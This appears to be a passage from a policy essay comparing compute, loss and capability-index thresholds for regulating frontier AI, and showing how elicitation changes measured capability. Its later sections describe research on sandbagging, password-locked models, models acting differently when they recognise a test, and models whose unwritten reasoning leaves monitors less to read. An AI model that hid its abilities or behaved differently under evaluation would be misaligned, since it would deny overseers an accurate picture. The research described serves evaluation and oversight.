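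McCandlish's statement, four days later, undercuts that comparison. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a frontier model could soon fall below California's. But Sacks has a point about small companies. If a developer runs Nvidia H100 chips at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each and pays $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes nearly 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

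### What better training methods do to a fixed line

If the compute needed for a given capability starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of r each year, it is C₀ ÷ rᵗ after t years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which puts r between 5.3 and 1.8. The table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and includes a much faster rate for comparison.

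| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 4-fold a year, the capability that California's threshold now catches will be reachable with less compute than Europe's threshold in under two years. To keep catching it, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a quarter every year. If the fall is 20-fold a year, California's threshold would have to be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so a threshold that low would cover many ordinary language models along with the dangerous ones.

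As compute prices fall, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90 per cent intervals, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶, assuming continued growth in training runs. The 10²⁶ forecast is probably too high if other developers are as economical with compute as Anthropic. A regulator with a fixed threshold may therefore spend more time each year on unremarkable models while equally capable ones fall below it.

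Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay steady. But this threshold depends only on the size of the largest run, so it rises as those runs grow, and a new model can fall below it even if it has the same dangerous ability as a model covered the year before.

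International agreements face a harder version of this problem because several proposals would enforce a pause on AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that trailing, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5, assuming that model took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods are three times as efficient. Both assumptions are guesses, but he is right that the effect of more efficient training depends on which ability worries the regulator.

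### Loss as a shared limit

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure its loss, testers take text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ N

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. At 25 per cent, the loss is 1.39. Perplexity, eᴸ, is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, as though the model faced two or four equally likely tokens at each step.

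On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that all developers should adopt the measure. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

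Loss has advantages as a dose. It reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do when models answer every question correctly. Developers also know the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before that stage, which may bring risks of its own.

Loss has also fallen as models have gained important abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes the passage in which he says this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked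 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers who stopped at 0.70 would do so because they could not tell what lay beyond it, whereas a toxicologist who sets a limit has some evidence of what happens above it.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out data from its own codebase. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures for all but the newest, an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

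That internal model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with about a year and a half at the earlier rate. Anyone negotiating a limit using the older trend would have badly overestimated the time left.

The acceleration may have a simpler explanation than AI research becoming seven times as productive. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI, which had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied that period's accumulated research and spare computing power at once. The bend in METR's line around March 2026 fits that account. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.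 He also passes on a concern that the early figures might not allow for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

The bend is hard to find in other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, shows no acceleration of similar size in 2026. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working through a problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The difficulty for a regulator is that the same fall in loss corresponded to different gains in capability before and after the bend.

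OpenAI's curve can also be used to check an earlier criticism of compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed greater capability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as developers were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The warning was right about the period that followed. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A rule that ignored reinforcement learning would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. Pretraining then improved quickly again, so a rule that discounted it would have missed an important part of the later progress.

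### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's December reply used OpenAI's models to show how far loss and ability can diverge. He compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and did the same for three Claude models. The figures below come from 机器之心, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports nearly all of them.

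| Model | Text used to measure loss | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's code | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's code | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 140.5 |

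o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound, since regulators mainly want assurance that a model the limit permits can't do much harm.

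These scores come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in the form available to the public, which could distort comparisons between the two companies. This difference can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because both are OpenAI models. OpenAI's curve also has a long flat stretch during which its models plainly improved, and this supports the same conclusion without relying on Anthropic's index.

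Comparing companies is harder still. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. If a limit had forbidden models with a loss below 0.70 on their own company's chart, it would have ruled out Anthropic's Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, while OpenAI was still approaching the limit three and a half years later.

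Part of the gap comes from how companies split text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the negative log probabilities of its tokens add up to 300. A company that splits the passage into 300 tokens reports a loss of 1.0, while one that splits it into 400 reports 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's reported loss. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still be testing on different text. They would need a shared passage that no model had seen in training, which an outside body could keep secret and use to test the models itself. Mowshowitz thinks comparability can wait, because the first thing to learn is how loss changes between successive models from the same company.

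A developer could also make its reported loss look worse without weakening the finished product. It could change how quickly it lowers the learning rate near the end of training, add another training objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. But it could only lower its score on a capability index by releasing a worse product or lying about the results.

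Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning. He regards that route as more dangerous because an error in how a training task awards points can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developer didn't want. Anthropic ran an automated check for misaligned behaviour on four recent models. Lower scores are better, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67.

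Four models from one company are limited evidence, which Kaplan calls preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. But OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Both companies may be right about the danger they describe. If so, limiting one stage of training moves risk to the other stage.

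Lorica points out another problem with any pause at a fixed loss. Developers could use the time to find better training methods, and would then advance faster than before once the limit lifted. The pause would still give safety research more time, but less than its length suggests.

### How a capability index works

A capability index measures the finished model, so it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Epoch AI, the research group behind the best-known index, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. The method estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a high score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

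Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues set out the model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce thousands of published results. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as models have enough benchmarks in common. The index can therefore span years in which new benchmarks replaced old ones that had become too easy.

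The formula depends on capability C and difficulty D only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty also leaves them unchanged if every a is halved. The data therefore don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch set both by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

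Celsius temperature has the same property. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 149 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5, a difference of 8.5 points and a ratio of 1.06. If the scale set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at zero, they would score 19 and 10.5, which is the same difference but a ratio of 1.81.

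Toxicologists divide a dose by an uncertainty factor, and a hundredth of a dose is the same amount in any unit of mass. Dividing a capability index score of 150 by 10 gives 15, which corresponds to no particular level of capability, and the result would change if Epoch moved the index's zero point. A regulator could still set a threshold a fixed number of points below a worrying score, but it would need another reason for the size of the gap, because the usual factor of 10 has no meaning on this scale.

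Even the differences between scores on a capability index depend on the index's formula. Suppose ten extra points triple a model's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly. A model whose score matches the benchmark's difficulty gets 50 per cent right, one ten points higher gets 75 per cent, and one 20 points higher gets 90 per cent. Both steps are ten points on the index, but the first adds 25 percentage points of correct answers and the second adds 15. The formula doesn't make the two steps equal in harm either. Ten points might add nothing to a model's usefulness in making a weapon, or they might enable it to help users with the last step they had been unable to complete.

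The estimates are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An interval that wide could easily include a legal threshold. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but smaller gaps could be. Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly worse loss than an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 (0.243 against 0.238), yet it scores slightly higher (177.4 against 175.8). This could be another case where a lower loss doesn't mean greater ability, or it could be noise.

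The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Measured progress therefore depends partly on whether the benchmarks resemble what developers have been training for, and scores on any benchmark change with elicitation.

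A more basic limitation of a general index for safety is that it averages over many abilities, while most capability thresholds concern one. Two models could both score 150, one strong at virology and the other at programming, and a biosecurity official would want to treat them differently. A developer could also remove dangerous biology from a model's training text and hardly change its overall score. Faisal reports that Kaplan's own proposal would add to an index direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results on models the public can't yet use.

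### Selecting models and marking danger

All three measures can help select models for scrutiny, because each becomes available at a different time. Compute is known before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for preparations. Loss is known at the end of pretraining, and a developer can use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. An index score requires the finished model, but it covers everything that training has added. A regulator could examine any model that crossed a threshold on any one of these measures. For example, a loss threshold of 0.88 would catch GPT-4.5 and an index threshold of 140 would catch o1 and o3, but either threshold alone would miss at least one of the three models.

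A broader filter also selects more harmless models. This is a modest problem if selection leads only to notification and testing, but a serious one if it blocks a release, so the case for using compute as a filter does not justify using it as a ban. Loss is best suited to comparing models within one company until developers agree on a common text for measuring it. A capability index works across companies, but someone has to decide how to test each model and what to do when a score's uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

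Compute, loss and capability index scores cannot yet be used to mark a level of danger. The same amount of compute produces more capability each year, and models with the same loss have had index scores 22 points apart. An index score is more consistent in meaning, but it describes general ability, and nobody has measured how much harm follows from another ten points. A developer could stop at a chosen score as a precaution, which might be wise. That score would still be more like the export-control threshold of 28,000 MTOPS than the nuclear engineers' k-effective of 1.0, because nothing known to be dangerous happens at that score.

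This also settles a mark left open in the comparison with older fields. General-purpose AI gets a "partly", as export control of computers did, because governments can agree on units for it but those units track danger poorly. A better unit may not be enough, since the officials who replaced MTOPS still had no way to know how much speed was too much.

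## Laboratory experiments: how measured capability changes with the test

Every score in a capability index comes from a test, and the same model can score very differently when testers change the conditions. Researchers have studied this by taking one model and varying the prompt, the tools and software around it, the amount of further training, or the computing time allowed per task.

### Why a low score proves little

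When an inspector weighs plutonium, the reading may be above or below the true mass. If the inspector checks the scale against a known weight and averages several readings, the result will be close to the true mass.

A toxicity test is less direct, but toxicologists can still calculate how much harm they might have missed. Suppose they give 50 rats the same dose and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness is p, the chance of seeing no illness is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.058, so the toxicologists can be 95 per cent confident that the dose makes fewer than 6 per cent of such rats ill.

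Now suppose testers ask a model to carry out a cyberattack 50 times and it fails every time. The same arithmetic puts its success rate below 6 per cent, but only with the prompt, tools and computing budget that the testers chose. An attacker will look for conditions that work better. What matters for safety is the best result anyone could get from the model, and testers try only some of the possible conditions:

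best score the testers found ≤ best score anyone could get

A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what a system can do. Repeating the test under the same conditions reduces random error but does not narrow the gap between measured and actual capability.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, describes careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, count adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind AI evaluations and argue that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulators to make developers state these assumptions openly.

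A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because completing a task shows that the model can do it under those conditions. But a score can still overstate the model's ability if the model made lucky guesses, saw the answers in training or cheated. AISI warns that cheating can have this effect, and its staff read the records of test runs to check for it. A score can be treated as a lower bound on ability only if it passes checks like these.

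### Cheap additions to a finished model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared techniques that developers and users apply after a model's main training. Because benchmarks use different units, the researchers converted each improvement into training compute. They measured how a model trained with compute C scored with the technique, then estimated the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The ratio C′ ÷ C is the compute-equivalent gain.

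For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

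The table gives one example for each source of variation. Some techniques belong to more than one row. Toolformer, for instance, needed further training before it could use its tools.

| What changes | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
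| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | No change |
| Agent software | Copies of the model share out subtasks and learn from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Further training | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | No change |
| Computing time | Producing 100 solutions and submitting the one a second program rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

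These gains weaken compute thresholds further. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at half Europe's threshold. With a 20-fold gain, it would perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, on the tasks that benefit. SB 53 counts further training towards the total, but an extra 0.1 per cent would hardly change it. Many more people could also afford the further training than the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and 0.1 per cent of that is $50,000.

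Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments, so they had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on a test of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

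The models in that comparison are several generations old, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their products. Current models reason step by step without being asked, so testers gain less from prompting them to do so than they did in 2023. Later experiments have focused on the agent software and on how long a model is allowed to work.

### More computing time per task

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can produce while working through a problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same agent software and the same tasks from five benchmarks. When a session grew long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary so that the model could continue. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers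 per attempt. In five of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
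| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the programming benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25 per cent when testers allowed 10 million. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold, so extra computing time does not always help.

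Even on HealthBench, though, splitting the full token budget into ten shorter attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50 to 78 per cent. A user would still have to recognise the good answer among the ten, so this overstates what most people would get. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget helped slightly on average but lowered the scores of the three newest models. The best way to use a budget depends on both the task and the model, so testers who try only one way can underestimate what a model can do.

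Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models revise their answers added 25 points when the software told them whether they were right and 9 points when it did not. A hacker gets this kind of feedback because each attempt either works or fails, but in biology getting it usually takes slow laboratory work. A test with instant feedback may therefore be realistic for hacking but overstate a model's ability at other dangerous tasks.

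Cybersecurity research provides similarly strong evidence that measured capability changes with the test. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, published results from their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

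AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would bring success to about 35 per cent. A curve like this has no obvious point at which to stop testing. Attackers can afford to continue for some time, since an attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

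The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI calculates a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. AISI also found that the trend among models of the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

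AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million limit for its regular series. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time and that, without it, the best models solve too many tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking progress, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. The resulting figures were not meant for regulators to use in deciding whether a model is safe.

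A related problem arises when a test's tasks are too easy for the model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 12 hours. The estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the limit of the model's ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

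AISI has also built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range. AISI expected further gains with more than 100 million tokens. These networks have no active defenders and the model starts with access to them, so the results measure what it can do against an easy target.

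### The software around the model: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. The games are harmless, but they show unusually clearly how much the surrounding software affects the score.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly at the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings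 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and that the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then measured an even larger difference on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard software with an adapted setup that uses OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. ARC Prize ran the newer GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

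| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapted one. The effect of one condition can therefore depend on another, and testers who vary them one at a time may miss the best combination. Trying every combination soon becomes expensive. Five options each for the prompt, software, further training and computing time make 5⁴ = 625 tests. At about $17,000 each, the lowest cost of any run in ARC Prize's results, they would cost more than $10 million.

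The gap persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapted setup, it became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a result that ARC Prize lists under 17 November 2026. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize defends both measurements. The standard setup makes comparisons fair because it treats every company's model alike, while the adapted setup indicates what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted score is the better guide to danger, because OpenAI offers those features to any programmer who uses its service. If a capability threshold were set at 90 per cent on a test like this, GPT-6.2 Astra would be above it or well below it depending on the setup.

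A developer could also benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI had good reason to find out why its model was failing at puzzle games. But a company whose model scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge avoids costly safeguards, so it has much less reason to look for a setting that would triple the score.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

In most tests, nobody knows the model's full ability, so nobody can say how much of it the testers missed. Some researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves, training a "password-locked" model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password shows what it can do, and evaluators then try to reach that score without the password.

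In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering a model's hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that better prompts and further training could recover these abilities, but activation steering, which changes the numbers passing through a model without changing its weights, could not. They recommended further training.

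In 2026, *Reference-Grafting* retested activation steering, which had failed earlier, giving evaluators good grounds to dismiss it in 2025. The experiments used eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. When the researchers chose carefully where in the model to intervene, steering recovered as much ability on multiple-choice reasoning questions as further training, the method evaluators had recommended. Steering also recovered hidden programming skill in three models built for coding.

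The new version still failed completely on models whose abilities were hidden by another method, circuit-breaking. An evaluator who used only activation steering on one of those models might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

These experiments may make evaluation look easier than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team could identify models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. Further training again gave good results, but the paper cautions that a password lock may be easier to overcome than underperformance caused by a model's own goals or reasoning. The study had only ten models and one evaluating team, too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed. The team also tried several of the more promising techniques only after the game, when it already knew which models were sandbagging.

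Most low scores probably have simpler causes than a model deliberately hiding its capabilities, such as a small token budget or unsuitable software. Ordinary elicitation can correct for these. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Physical hazards depend on preparation too

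Specialists in older fields might object that variation in AI test scores needs no special treatment, because regulators already set limits for hazards that vary with processing or use. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and it becomes far more dangerous when enrichment raises that share. The IAEA's significant quantity allows for this with a lower figure for highly enriched uranium. Similarly, regulators set limits for medicines even though a drug may be much more potent when injected than when swallowed.

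The important difference is that nuclear assessors know the most dangerous preparation of their material. Enrichment cannot exceed 100 per cent, and physicists can calculate what happens at any level up to that. The US rule on storage racks can therefore require a calculation for the worst case, a flooded rack of the most reactive fuel. Reactor operators don't have to allow for someone later inventing a way to make the fuel more reactive.

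Drug absorption has a similar ceiling. If the body absorbs 20 per cent of a drug from a tablet, no new formulation can raise the amount absorbed more than fivefold, because nobody can absorb more than the whole dose. A toxicologist who knows this can set a limit that covers every formulation, including future ones.

Testers of AI models don't know the upper limit of a model's performance when they run a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, says that there will always be a way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. It cites researchers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by adding tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Testers could not have known from the original scores alone that such a large gain was possible, or whether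 a larger one was.

The paper proposes that testers aim for the effort a motivated attacker would make. They can then state a bounded result, for example that a model failed with every published technique and $1,000 of computing time per task. Such a result is useful while its assumptions hold. It is most reliable when people can reach the model only through the developer's service, because the developer controls which tools and kinds of further training they can use and can withdraw the model if someone finds a better technique. It is least reliable for downloadable weights, because users can apply methods developed after testing ended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the other software they connect to.

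The contrast is weaker for some older hazards. Officials who set limits on single computers didn't know how powerful a cluster engineers could build from smaller machines, and biologists cannot list every change that would make a pathogen more dangerous. AI resembles these cases more than it resembles uranium, and in these cases fixed limits worked poorly or experts relied on judgement.

As a practical stopping rule, AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. This would catch many tests that end too early. But a plateau shows only that using a larger budget in the same way does not help. On HealthBench, a larger budget barely raised scores until researchers divided it into separate attempts. A developer can allow for untried techniques by setting its threshold below the level it considers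 dangerous, but it cannot calculate how large that allowance should be the way a pharmacologist can calculate the fivefold limit on absorption.

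## Trials with people and risk models: whether capability predicts harm

A toxicologist can use a dose-response curve to read off how much harm to expect from 5 milligrams of a chemical, but nobody has such a curve for AI. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much an AI model improves what people can do. They then build risk models to estimate the resulting harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause it.

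### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial has the same basic design as a toxicologist's rat study. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one with an AI system and the internet and one with the internet alone. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and a large enough difference in results is probably due to the system. Researchers often report a risk ratio, the success rate with the system divided by the success rate without it. If 30 per cent succeed with the system and 20 per cent without it, the ratio is 1.5.

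Researchers running an uplift trial can't ask people to cause real harm, so participants work on a proxy, a safer task that calls for similar knowledge or skill. Toxicologists can observe the illness itself in a rat study, but uplift researchers observe only how well people did at the proxy, so they need further evidence that the proxy resembles the harmful task.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

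*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of hands-on work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the team gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use in gene therapy.

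A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. Participants worked alone, without instructions for the tasks, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

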